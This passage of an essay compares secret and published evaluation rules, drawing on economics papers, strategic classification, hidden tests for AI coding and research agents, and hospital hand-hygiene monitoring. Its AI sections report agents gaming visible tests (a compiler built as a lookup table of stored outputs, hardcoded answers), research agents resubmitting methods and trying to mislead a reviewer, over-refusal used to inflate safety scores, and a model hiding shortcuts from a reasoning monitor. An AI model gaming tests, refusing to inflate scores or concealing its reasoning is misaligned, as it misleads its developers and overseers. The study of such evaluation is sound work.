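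- The measurement errors are tiny or almost perfectly correlated, so the principal loses little by paying mainly for one task.

In each of these extreme cases, the principal does almost as well as if it knew which task the agent found easier. Numerical calculations show that the advantage of secrecy also extends to less extreme cases. But a risk-averse agent will accept the uncertainty only in return for higher pay. Publishing the rule is better when the principal already knows which task the agent finds easier, when the agent is too tolerant of risk to work on both tasks, or when the agent's preference for one task is at least as strong as the principal's desire for balance (*δ* ≤ *λ*).

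### An AI that maximizes its expected score

Developers usually train an AI agent by reinforcement learning to maximize its average reward. An agent that did this perfectly would behave like the one in the last row of the table. It would treat a hidden coin toss that rewards either companionship or sleep at a rate of 2.25 the same as a published rate of 1.125 for each, and would put all its effort into whichever was easier. A real model may depart from this ideal, but a company that relied on secret weights to keep its assistant's efforts balanced would need evidence that the assistant avoids risk.

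Secrecy worked in the five-channel example even though that assistant also cared only about its average score. The two models differ in the agent's options and in what the secret scheme replaces. In the two-task model, the agent can save effort by dropping one task and still be rewarded half the time for the one it keeps. In the five-channel example, taking care raises the score on every channel, so the assistant saves nothing by neglecting one, and faking each channel takes separate effort. The five-channel draw replaces a score based on one known channel, whereas Ederer and colleagues compare their coin toss with published schemes that can already reward both tasks. They add that hiding the choice of measure becomes much more attractive if measurement is so costly that a principal can use only one.

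Their model closest to the five-channel draw has many tasks, of which each agent dislikes one, and the principal rewards a random selection. If there are five tasks and the disliked one is 1.25 times as costly as the rest, rewarding three at random instead of one, with total effort held constant, makes the gap in effort between the disliked task and the others almost seven times as wide. Rewarding fewer tasks gives the agent a stronger reason to hedge but exposes it to more risk. The gap again depends on *r*, and a risk-neutral agent would put no effort into the task it disliked.

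Ederer and colleagues consider only linear formulas, which multiply each measurement by a rate and add the results. They point out that a published nonlinear formula could give the agent the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost to the principal. They leave such formulas out because people find complicated pay schemes hard to understand. Although this is a good reason when the agent is a hospital manager, it is a weak one when the agent is a program. A company worried about lopsided care could instead publish a score that penalizes imbalance, such as the geometric mean of the channels.

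In an earlier version of the paper, the principal chose the weights after seeing the results, which balanced the agent's efforts even better than choosing them by coin toss. Giving this power to a company that scores its own product would be dangerous, because the company could choose whichever weights made the product look good.

### When people guess the rule

In the models so far, the scored party knows the possible rules and how likely each one is. A person facing a secret rule usually knows neither and has to guess. Even a nearly correct guess can cause a lot of harm.

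This problem belongs to *strategic classification*, the study of programs that accept or reject people who can alter the data the program uses. Researchers mostly assume that the rule is public and design it to withstand these alterations. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair et al., 2021) examines what happens if a firm uses such a rule but keeps it secret. It defines the *price of opacity* as the rule's error rate when people respond to their guess about the rule, minus its error rate when they respond to the rule itself. If the price is positive, the firm would make fewer mistakes by publishing the rule.

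Suppose a council scores older residents from 0 to 100 to decide who can safely go on living alone, and everyone with a true score of 50 or more can. Residents can add up to 10 points by preparing for the assessment visit, for instance by resting the day before and rehearsing their answers, so the council sets the pass mark at 60. If it publishes the mark, everyone at 50 or above prepares as much as necessary and passes. Everyone below 50 fails however hard they prepare, so the council makes no mistakes.

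Now the council hides the mark, and residents conclude from their neighbours' results that it is 57. A woman with a true score of 52 prepares until she expects to reach 57, three points below the actual mark of 60. Another, at 58, thinks she is safe and doesn't prepare. Everyone with a true score between 50 and 60 fails, although all of them can live alone. If there are 1,000 residents, spread evenly between 30 and 80, the council wrongly fails 200 of them, and the price of opacity is 20 percentage points. Yet only 60 residents, those with true scores between 57 and 60, would pass the guessed mark but fail the actual one without preparing.

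Guessing too high does less harm here. If residents believed the mark was 63, those between 50 and 53 would give up because they could not reach it, and the council would wrongly fail 60 people. Many others would pass after preparing more than they needed to.

Ghalme and colleagues define the *enlargement set* as the people whose result depends on whether they know the rule. They prove that all of these people would pass under the published rule and fail under the hidden one. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each qualified person in the set and removes one for each unqualified person. The published rule wrongly passes every unqualified person in the set, so there cannot be more of them than that rule's total errors. This means secrecy increases total errors whenever the set is more than twice as large as the group that the published rule misclassifies. In the council's case, the published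 rule misclassifies nobody, so secrecy increases errors if the set contains anyone.

The council suffers partly because it cannot predict what mark residents will guess. If it knew that everyone expected a mark of 57, it could lower the real mark to 57. It would then wrongly pass the 60 people between 47 and 50 instead of wrongly failing 200, but it would still do worse than under the published rule.

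Ghalme and colleagues also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper. They simulated applicants who saw some past decisions, guessed the rule from them, and adjusted details such as their credit card use. Secrecy lowered the lender's accuracy by about 9 percentage points when applicants saw few decisions, and by about 4 points even when they saw 4,096. When applicants had very few examples to learn from, the lender rejected roughly half of the creditworthy applicants it would have approved if the rule had been published. The simulation does not show how real applicants behave, and it counts people as creditworthy if Prosper's own risk system graded them well, whether or not they repaid.

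The harm would fall unevenly, because only people with many friends who have applied can make a good guess at the mark. In the council's case, isolated residents would be the most likely to misjudge the mark, and they may also be the people whose wellbeing it is most important to measure accurately.

Secrecy can also reduce errors. Ghalme and colleagues constructed a population of two overlapping groups in which the hidden rule was consistently more accurate. An earlier paper, *Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016), measures the opposite quantity, the designer's error under a published algorithm divided by the error under a hidden one. It assumes that people report truthfully when the algorithm is hidden, so secrecy never looks worse. In one of its examples, the number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if schools announced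 that they counted books when admitting pupils, parents would buy more of them.

Which assumption is more realistic depends on what the evaluator hides. Parents who don't know that books count will not buy them for that reason, and a woman who doesn't know about a sensor cannot prepare for it. If she knows that someone is monitoring her and has to guess only the weights, the model by Ghalme and colleagues fits better. Hiding the existence of a channel is therefore the kind of secrecy most likely to prevent her from gaming it, but it also deprives her of any chance to refuse it.

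### When the rule keeps changing

An evaluator that discovers its mistakes will want to revise its rule, but people will have learned from the earlier versions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models a decision-maker that judges a long series of people and learns after each decision whether it was right. Each new person sees the past rules but not the current one, and responds to a weighted average of them, with older rules counting for less. A number *γ* between 0 and 1 sets how slowly a rule loses weight as it ages.

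Shao and colleagues compare the number of mistakes that the decision-maker can be sure not to exceed with and without publication. Leaving aside a smaller logarithmic term, hiding the current rule multiplies this number by up to

*k*<sub>in</sub> / (1 − *γ*)

where *k*<sub>in</sub> is the largest number of different starting positions from which people can come to look the same.

The factor 1/(1 − *γ*), which is 10 when *γ* = 0.9, arises because people remember past rules. When the decision-maker corrects its rule, people keep preparing for the old one until the new one dominates their average of past and current rules. The algorithm that Shao and colleagues propose therefore keeps each rule until people's estimate of it is roughly accurate. At *γ* = 0.9, it waits until the rule has made 12 mistakes, then learns from the last one.

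The factor *k*<sub>in</sub> comes from information the council loses when it hides the rule. Suppose three kinds of resident can all present themselves in the same way, only one kind should pass, and the current rule fails everybody. If the council has published the rule, a resident can see that no presentation will get her through, so she has no reason to change how she presents herself. The council then sees which kind of resident it wrongly failed. If the rule is hidden, she may adopt the common presentation, hoping it works, and the council learns that it wrongly failed someone but not which kind of resident she was.

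These are worst-case results. Shao and colleagues prove that each factor is unavoidable in some situations, but not that both must apply at once. They consider only decision-makers that do not randomize, and assume that some rule would have judged everyone correctly. When there are few candidate rules, a cautious algorithm can limit mistakes to roughly the number of rules, however long people's memories are. The model also leaves out the fact that an evaluator of wellbeing would seldom find out for certain whether its last judgment was right.

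A decision-maker that does randomize can also draw a rule for each person and show that person the result. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) compared this with telling people only the odds. They measured *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those that the best single rule would have made. When people knew only the odds, regret could grow in proportion to the number of people judged. When people saw the actual rule before responding, some algorithms made regret grow more slowly than that, so the average excess mistakes per person shrank toward zero.

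The random draw still protects the decision-maker, because an opponent who chooses which people to send cannot foresee the rule. Those people can then respond to the real rule instead of a guess. Ahmadi and colleagues study how to sort people correctly. Their advice would not suit the five-channel example, where showing the assistant the draw would bring the faking back.

### Telling people part of the rule

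An evaluator can also reveal only part of the truth about its rule. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024), everyone starts with the same beliefs about which rule is in force. The evaluator may announce a list of possible rules, which must include the real one. People discard any rules not on the list, then weigh their chance of passing against the effort of improving their score.

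In one of the paper's examples, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and only people at 1.9 or above are qualified. Passing gives a person a benefit of 1, and each point they add to their score reduces that benefit by 1. If the decision-maker publishes its rule, the best pass mark it can choose is 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above then raises their score to 2, including the unqualified people between 1 and 1.9, who make up 45% of the population. The rule classifies the other 55% correctly.

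Now suppose people believe there is a 90% chance that the mark is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, and the decision-maker says only that it is one of the two. Someone at 1.5 will climb 0.3 to reach 1.8, where she believes she has a 90% chance of passing. Reaching 2 would mean climbing another 0.2 for only 10 more percentage points, so she stops at 1.8 and fails, because the mark is in fact 2. Someone at 1.95 believes she already has a 90% chance and needs to climb only 0.05 to be certain of passing, so she does and passes. The people who pass are exactly those who are qualified.

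The announcement in this example adds nothing to what people already believed, so silence would have worked equally well. Partial release is more useful when people's beliefs are less accurate. For example, they might instead give a probability of 50% to a mark of 1.5, 45% to 1.8 and 5% to 2. If the decision-maker stays silent, qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 will not think the climb worth the effort, and it will wrongly fail 2.5% of the population. If it rules out 1.5, their beliefs return to 90% for 1.8 and 10% for 2, and every decision is correct again.

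This method requires the decision-maker to know what people believe. Even then, Cohen and colleagues show that finding the best list can be computationally intractable when those beliefs follow no simple pattern. The method is also hard to repeat, because people who see their neighbours fail at 1.8 will stop expecting that mark.

The scheme is ethically difficult because, although everything the decision-maker says is true, it succeeds because people still believe the mark is probably 1.8 when it is 2. A notice can omit details of a monitoring system and still give people a fair idea of what they are accepting. But if an evaluator chooses its omissions to preserve a particular mistake, it is much harder to say that people have agreed to the arrangement.

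### Which assumptions fit the assistant and the woman

The assistant and the woman differ in what they know about a secret rule, how they treat risk, and how often they encounter the rule. The models differ in their assumptions about these three things.

| Model | What the scored party knows | Attitude to risk | Repeated play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-channel draw | The number of channels, the costs and the odds | Neutral | One round; a new draw is needed each time |
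| Ederer and colleagues | Which task is cheaper, both possible pay formulas and the odds | Averse | One round |
| Akyol and colleagues | Nothing about a hidden algorithm, so it reports truthfully | Not modelled under secrecy | One round |
| Ghalme and colleagues | A guess based on past decisions | In the main model, none: it treats the guess as certain | One round, after seeing past cases |
| Shao and colleagues | Past rules but not the current one | Not modelled: it picks whatever its average of past rules favours | Many rounds, with a new person each time |
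| Ahmadi and colleagues | Either the odds or the rule actually drawn | Neutral | Many rounds, with a new person each time |
| Cohen and colleagues | Shared beliefs and a truthful list of possible rules | Neutral | One round |

An assistant in training is scored thousands of times, so it can learn to respond to any hidden measure that affects its rewards, including a secret scoring rule. A secret draw used in training therefore works at best like a published average of the channels.

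The woman is probably the more risk-averse of the two, because she meets the rule rarely and has a great deal to lose. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, a risk-averse agent who cannot tell which measure counts will attend to all of them, which is beneficial because the agent's effort is useful work. But if the woman is afraid of having to leave her home, she may put her effort into concealment, guarding her questionnaire answers, her bedtime and what she tells her daughter, when a published rule would have led her to guard only one of them.

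Ederer and colleagues also assume that the principal pays the agent enough extra to make up for the uncertainty, which is why they count secrecy as a cost to the principal. A company that kept the woman guessing would owe her no such payment, so it would not consider her worry when deciding whether to keep the secret.

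## Hidden tests for AI coding and research agents

Software developers already keep some tests secret from the AI agents that write their code. A coding agent writes a program, runs it against automated tests, and revises it until they pass. Because the agent can see those tests, it can satisfy them without writing a good program. The developer may not notice, since agents now write more code than anyone can review. Developers can check for this with a second set of tests that the agent never sees. The visible tests are a disclosed channel, and the hidden ones are covert only toward the agent.

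### The gap between two pass rates

*SpecBench* (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, contains 30 programming tasks, each with a written specification and, on average, 59 visible tests and 93 hidden ones. The smallest task, a parser for a common data format, takes about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, the core of an operating system, takes about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the hidden tests combine the same features as a real user would. For a database program, separate visible tests might check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a hidden test requires all three in a single query.

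The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate

Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, after *reward hacking*, the usual machine learning term for gaming. They did about 2,000 runs in all, using coding agents from OpenAI and Anthropic and an open-source agent with several other models. Visible scores were close to perfect in most settings, but hidden scores varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, had average gaps of 43 to 48 points.

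The gap also grew with the size of the program. The paper's abstract reports an increase of 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The body reports 27 points at the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, so this figure describes the worst runs rather than typical ones. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000.

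The most blatant case involved writing a C compiler, a program that translates C code into machine instructions. OpenAI's agent, Codex, ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the stored output for each test. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure chose the lookup table because it selected versions by their visible scores, much as users had favoured, in their ratings, the GPT-4o update that OpenAI soon withdrew.

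### Gaming or inability

Ordinary mistakes can produce a gap between the two sets of tests, though Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming because a program that met the specification would pass both. Suppose an honest programmer gets each feature right 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent. A test of one feature passes 95% of the time, but a test that needs four features to work passes only 0.95⁴ = 81% of the time, and one that needs eight passes 66% of the time. The gaps are 14 and 29 points. If larger programs have more features that must work together, the gap will also grow with program size.

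Several of the paper's results fit this explanation. Weaker models had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues read a selection of the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had written each feature as a separate piece that could not share information with the rest. One database built this way passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, and the researchers do not consider it deliberate gaming.

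They also added tests of combined features to the visible set. If the agents could already do the work and only lacked a reason to, this should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on one database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely moved on several others. These results suggest that some combinations are hard to program.

The paper's appendix describes a second C compiler, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Nobody had optimized it against SpecBench, but it still passed fewer of the hidden tests (83.3%) than the visible ones (97.8%). It mostly failed by accepting invalid programs, which the well-known test set its developers relied on never checks for. Zhao and colleagues count the result as reward hacking of that test set, but it could equally be an oversight that nobody had tested for.

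A developer who only wants to know whether a program works can trust the hidden score more than the visible one, whatever caused the gap between them. The cause matters when choosing a remedy. Hidden tests stop an agent from passing with a lookup table, because it cannot store answers to questions it has never seen. If the agent cannot make the features work together, hidden tests reveal the problem but do not fix it. Similarly, if the older woman's questionnaire scores rise while a visiting nurse finds her no better, the assistant may have coached her answers, or it may have cheered her up but been unable to help with the pain the nurse noticed.

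### How much hidden tests add to other checks

Telling gaming from inability requires looking at what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark first released in November 2025, compared hidden tests with other ways of detecting gaming. The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. They removed 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and ran these after the agent had finished. Each agent worked in a folder where it could read and edit the remaining tests. The researchers also checked whether the agent had altered the test files, and asked language models to read the finished code and judge whether it was an honest attempt. People then reviewed the suspicious cases.

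In 14 runs, the code passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Seven were cases of gaming, three were shortcuts that worked for many inputs without solving the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Failing a hidden test was therefore a reason to investigate but not proof of gaming.

The hidden tests also failed to catch some shortcuts. In three runs, Claude Code found a shortcut that passed every test, including the hidden ones. In other runs, an agent hardcoded answers to so few tests that it failed even the visible set, so an evaluator who checked only runs with perfect visible scores would have overlooked these cases.

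The language models were better judges. On problems with sound tests, GPT-5 had one false positive and, as far as the researchers know, missed no gaming. Gabor and colleagues conclude that hidden tests added very little. But their comparison used only 12 confirmed cases, and they did not read most of the code that no method had flagged. They also expect judging to be harder in larger programs, where other researchers have had less success with it.

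The two studies probably disagree about the value of hidden tests because they hid different kinds. Gabor and colleagues held back a random share of one set of tests, so the hidden tests had the same blind spots as the visible ones and mainly caught memorized answers. Zhao and colleagues hid a more demanding kind of test, which catches more but can make inability look like gaming. An evaluator of wellbeing has a similar choice. Holding back the sleep sensor's data from randomly chosen nights would reveal little that the other nights don't. An interview would reveal more, but its results could differ from the sensor's for many reasons other than gaming.

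Nine of the contest problems had tests that contained errors or rejected some correct answers. Codex wrote test answers into its code on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 problems with sound tests. An agent that cannot pass honestly has more reason to cheat. A wellbeing score that good care cannot raise would create the same incentive, whether or not the score's weights were secret.

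These studies mostly tested models that have since been replaced, and current models differ widely in how often they reward hack. In tests by the security company Gray Swan, which Fakti.bg reported in *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. An Alignment Forum post, *Why Do Models Task Game*, found that DeepSeek v4 Pro's behavior was influenced by its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability, and whether partial success would earn points.

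### Research agents that knew the names of their tests

An experiment with a more open design also used hidden tests. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program in which AI agents did the work of safety researchers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and tried to correct one fault in a small open model. The agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

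The ten faults were:

- flattering users instead of telling them the truth
- giving harmful help when a user disguises the request
- obeying instructions planted in a document
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source does not support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- hiding uncertainty

The agents knew the names of the three to five benchmarks that determined their score, what each one measured, and how the untrained model had done. They never saw the test questions. A separate program ran the tests, using files that the agents had no permission to open, and returned only overall scores.

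For each fault, Chen and colleagues held back another benchmark. They write in the body of the report that the agents' briefing never mentioned it, but in an appendix they describe a note in the briefing about an unseen benchmark that would test the result again. The agents therefore probably knew that a hidden test existed but not what it was, which is partial disclosure. Each held-out benchmark used different scenarios, a different dataset or a different format. For planted instructions, for example, it tested the model while it was using software tools.

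The agents proposed 1,601 methods. For each of the ten faults, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score on the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve.

Scoring the agents on several benchmarks seems to have mattered. In a separate run, Chen and colleagues scored the agents on a single benchmark for planted instructions. The winning method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2% on a related one, and on another it left the model worse than before training.

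The training may also have made the models worse at following instructions. All ten selected models scored lower than their untrained versions on a test of this ability, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop on its own could have been chance, but all ten scores fell. The researchers had a rule for rejecting methods that damaged general ability, but with 200 questions it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

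### A published score that rewards balance

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

*c* = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, which for three benchmarks is

*G* = (*c*₁ × *c*₂ × *c*₃)^(1/3)

The geometric mean penalizes imbalance, as some invented results show.

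| Improvement on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

An agent with the results in the second row gains most by working on its weakest benchmark. Raising the 0.1 to 0.2 lifts the geometric mean from 0.40 to 0.50, whereas raising one of the 0.8s to 0.9 lifts it only to 0.42. The agents knew this because Chen and colleagues had explained the rule in the briefing. Publishing the rule did no obvious harm, since the best response was to improve on every benchmark, and the rule needed no secret draw like the one in the five-channel example.

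The rule needs adjusting when some measures have little room for improvement, because a single zero makes the whole score zero. Chen and colleagues had this problem when scoring larger models on ten faults at once. They took the geometric mean over only the faults that had improved, then multiplied it by the share that had improved. If eight of the ten improved by 0.5 each, the score would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.

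Balance does not protect against a trick that raises every measure. In the experiment with ten faults, the trick was to refuse more requests, which makes a model look safer on almost everything. One version of the model GLM-4-32B scored 48 out of 100, but the researchers rejected it because a separate check showed that it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed the check scored 22. Similarly, to catch an assistant that had persuaded the woman to tell everyone she was fine, the company would need a separate check on whether she felt free to complain.

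### What cheating remained possible

A monitoring system based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the records of the agents' work and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as attempts to cheat. In 26 cases, the agent had submitted the same method again, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten it had created training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the system that reviewed its proposals. Some attempts fell into more than one category. Only the repeated submissions worked. One reached the top three in its ranking, but none became the method the researchers reported.

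Hiding the questions prevented the agents from memorizing answers, as Codex did with its compiler, but they could still try again for a higher score. Retrying can work without any knowledge of the test if scores vary by chance.

### How a hidden test wears out

Honest agents can benefit from luck in the same way. Suppose 150 methods are equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 3 points. The highest score will then be about 8 points too high on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their best scores, each chosen from about 150, are biased upward for this reason.

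A held-out benchmark can correct this bias, provided that nobody uses it to choose the winner. Before their last tests, Chen and colleagues used it to select the best of the leading methods for each fault. If they chose among three equally good methods, with the same amount of chance variation, the winner's held-out score would be about 2.5 points too high. That bias is small, but after the selection the benchmark was no longer an untouched test of the chosen method.

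They therefore used a further audit, run with a tool called Petri, as the final test. In this audit, an AI system invents a new scenario, talks to the model for up to five turns, and rates the worst behaviour it finds. The selected methods did better than the untrained models on almost every fault. In a later experiment, however, agents used Petri scores as their target while training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. They closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score, close to the released version's 72%, but Petri was no longer an independent check on their work.

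An evaluator can reveal much more by reporting scores repeatedly. Imagine a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions with answers chosen by coin toss. A contestant submits 101 sheets of random answers and learns only the total score for each. She reverses every answer on the sheets that score below 50, so the sheets are now right on about 54% of the questions on average. She then takes the majority answer to each question across the 101 sheets. Her final sheet will score about 79 on the hidden test, but she can still expect to get only half of any new questions right.

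In 2015, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed limiting this leakage with a *reusable holdout*. The contestant has a set of practice questions, and the evaluator keeps a hidden set from the same source. When the contestant asks for a score, the evaluator compares her results on the two sets. If they are close, the evaluator reports only the practice score. The contestant already knew that score, so she learns almost nothing about the hidden questions. If the results differ by more than a set tolerance, the evaluator reports the hidden score with random noise added.

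With a tolerance of 5 points, for example, the evaluator would report 70 to a contestant who scored 70 on the practice set and 68 on the hidden set. If she scored 79 on the practice set and 50 on the hidden set, it might report 51, and she would know that her practice score was misleading. The tolerance also varies slightly at random, so she cannot work out the hidden score by finding exactly where the answer changes. Dwork and colleagues proved that an evaluator can answer a very large number of such requests accurately if the practice and hidden scores rarely differ by more than the tolerance. After a fixed number of these larger differences, the evaluator needs new questions.

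The method also needs a large hidden set. Chen and colleagues' benchmarks averaged about 200 questions. At that size, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 3.5 points, so the tolerance would have to be fairly wide. A dozen interviews with one woman would be far too few. The method would also suit SpecBench poorly, because its hidden tests are deliberately unlike the visible ones, and the two scores would often differ for that reason alone.

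Tests can also lose their value when they become public. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviews research on how prior exposure to test questions can make a model look more capable than it is. Evaluators can protect the questions or replace them. The review also cites an analysis that found 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had become poor at distinguishing between the leading models.

### When developers train on the monitor

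The monitor that flagged the 39 cheating attempts relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. One agent had described its repeated submissions as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Claude Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. If developers punished a model for revealing them, it might learn to keep cheating without mentioning it.

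Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures from a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. As training progressed, terms associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of it in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and Dragan and Popa (2026) discuss Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

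If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model did not mention would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and not part of any production model.

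Google now avoids training directly against its monitors. Hidden tests face a related difficulty, because models increasingly recognize evaluations even if the questions stay secret. Zvi Mowshowitz notes this in *Gemini 4 Argon*, and OpenAI has found it in models that reason more often about oversight and feedback.

### A test that watches nobody

Hidden software tests do not collect data about people. Zhao and colleagues hid their tests from a program and recorded only whether its code worked, so they did not need anyone's consent to the secrecy. They could hide the tests indefinitely without depriving anyone of the chance to object or correct a mistake. When a hidden test is no longer useful, researchers can write another, which mainly takes time.

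A wellbeing measure hidden only from the home assistant would still collect information about the woman. When it stopped being useful, the company would need a new one, such as a second sensor in her bedroom or an interview with her neighbour, and each replacement would reveal more about her life.

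## Secret and open observation of hand washing in hospitals

Hospitals have compared open and hidden measurement by counting how often staff clean their hands when they know somebody is watching and when they don't. Developers make a similar comparison between visible and hidden software tests.

The World Health Organization (WHO) asks health workers to clean their hands at five moments: before touching a patient, before a clean procedure such as preparing an injection, after possible contact with body fluids, after touching a patient, and after touching the patient's surroundings. Each of these moments is an *opportunity*, and *compliance* is the share of opportunities at which staff clean their hands.

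### A matched comparison

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) compared open and covert observers at a large teaching hospital in Kaohsiung, Taiwan, over 15 months. The 38 open observers were hospital employees, mostly nurses. The 93 covert observers were students on placement, mostly in medicine, and staff did not know the students were recording hand hygiene. To avoid taking notes in front of people, the students memorised short codes. For example, "14R" meant that a doctor had used hand rub (R) between one patient and the next, which covered moments 1 and 4.

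The observers recorded 31,522 opportunities, 4,581 openly and 26,941 covertly. Compliance was 81% under open observation and 59% under covert observation. These figures could differ because the two groups of observers watched different people in different places. Wu and colleagues therefore matched openly observed opportunities with covertly observed ones from the same department, occupation, type of location and time, which produced 3,047 pairs.

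| | Covertly observed worker cleaned hands | Covertly observed worker did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Openly observed worker cleaned hands** | 1,337 | 1,047 |
| **Openly observed worker did not** | 327 | 336 |

Adding the first row gives a compliance of 78% under open observation, and adding the first column gives 55% under covert observation. Pairs in which both workers did the same thing cancel out, so the difference comes from the other two cells:

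(1,047 − 327) / 3,047 = 23.6 percentage points

The difference varied a great deal between groups.

| Group | Open | Covert | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 84% | 54% | 30 |
| Physicians | 68% | 57% | 11 |
| Outpatient clinics | 65% | 24% | 41 |
| Intensive care | 81% | 69% | 11 |

Nurses scored 16 points higher than physicians under open observation but 3 points lower under covert observation. A hospital that relied on open observation might have trained the physicians and not the nurses. The figure for outpatient clinics is less certain than the others because it comes from only 133 pairs.

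Matching made the settings similar, but the observers still differed. Nurses did most of the open observation and medical students did most of the covert observation. The two professions may judge the same behaviour differently, although both groups took nearly the same course and had to pass the same test. The hospital also paid the students $0.30 for each opportunity they reported, which gave them a reason to watch at busy times, when compliance tends to be lower. The open observers received no payment and chose their own hours.

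The main matching also ignored which of the five moments a worker faced. This probably matters little, since the gap was still 22 points among the 650 pairs in which both workers faced the same moment. Wu and colleagues think an accurate measurement would need a controlled trial in which the same people observe both openly and covertly.

### Observers who rate their colleagues

*Compliance of Health Care Workers with Hand Hygiene Practices* (Pan, Tien and colleagues, 2013), an earlier study in Taipei, shows how much recorded compliance can depend on the observer. Medical students observing covertly recorded 44% compliance. Infection control nurses, who visited the wards openly, recorded 74%. The hospital had also appointed a doctor and a nurse on each ward as hand hygiene "ambassadors", who observed openly and recorded 94% among their own colleagues.

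Pan and colleagues did not match the students' observations with those of the other observers. Doctors cleaned their hands less often than other staff, and they made up 72% of the people the students watched but only 21% of those the infection control nurses watched. Still, the students recorded lower compliance than the other observers in every occupational group.

Staff knew that both the infection control nurses and the ambassadors were watching, so knowing they were observed does not by itself easily explain the 20-point difference between the two groups' results. Pan and colleagues suspect that peer pressure and more urgent duties kept the ambassadors from noticing or reporting lapses. Some of the gap between open and covert observation may therefore come from what observers write down. The daughter who might soften her reports so she can keep the home assistant is in much the same position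 as an ambassador.

The infection control nurses recorded a significant improvement in hand hygiene over the year, but the amount of hand rub, disinfectant and soap sent to the wards did not change significantly.

### Electronic counts with and without an observer

Electronic dispensers count every use whether or not anybody is watching, so they can show whether staff change their behaviour when observed or the observer just scores them generously. *Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring* (2014) tracked every dispenser in two hospital units for eight months, along with the movements of the hospital's auditors. Staff used dispensers within sight of an auditor 3.75 times an hour and those out of sight 1.48 times. In the few minutes before an auditor arrived, the rate was 1.50. The rate inside patients' rooms did not change significantly, so staff seem to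 have reacted mainly where the auditor could see them.

Casaroto, Generoso and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance*, fitted two intensive-care rooms in São Paulo with infrared cameras and electronic dispensers. The system measured 71% compliance when a human observer was present and 40% when none was. The observers, two physicians in uniform, told anyone who asked that they were looking for problems to correct in the unit, and as far as they knew the staff never learned their real purpose. The presence of another doctor may have been enough to change behaviour.

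The comparison is imperfect because the physicians observed for up to 15 minutes a day while the system ran day and night. Staff also moved the infrared camera and may not always have worn the badges that triggered reminders. Casaroto and colleagues suggest that some staff found the badges inconvenient or worried about being monitored.

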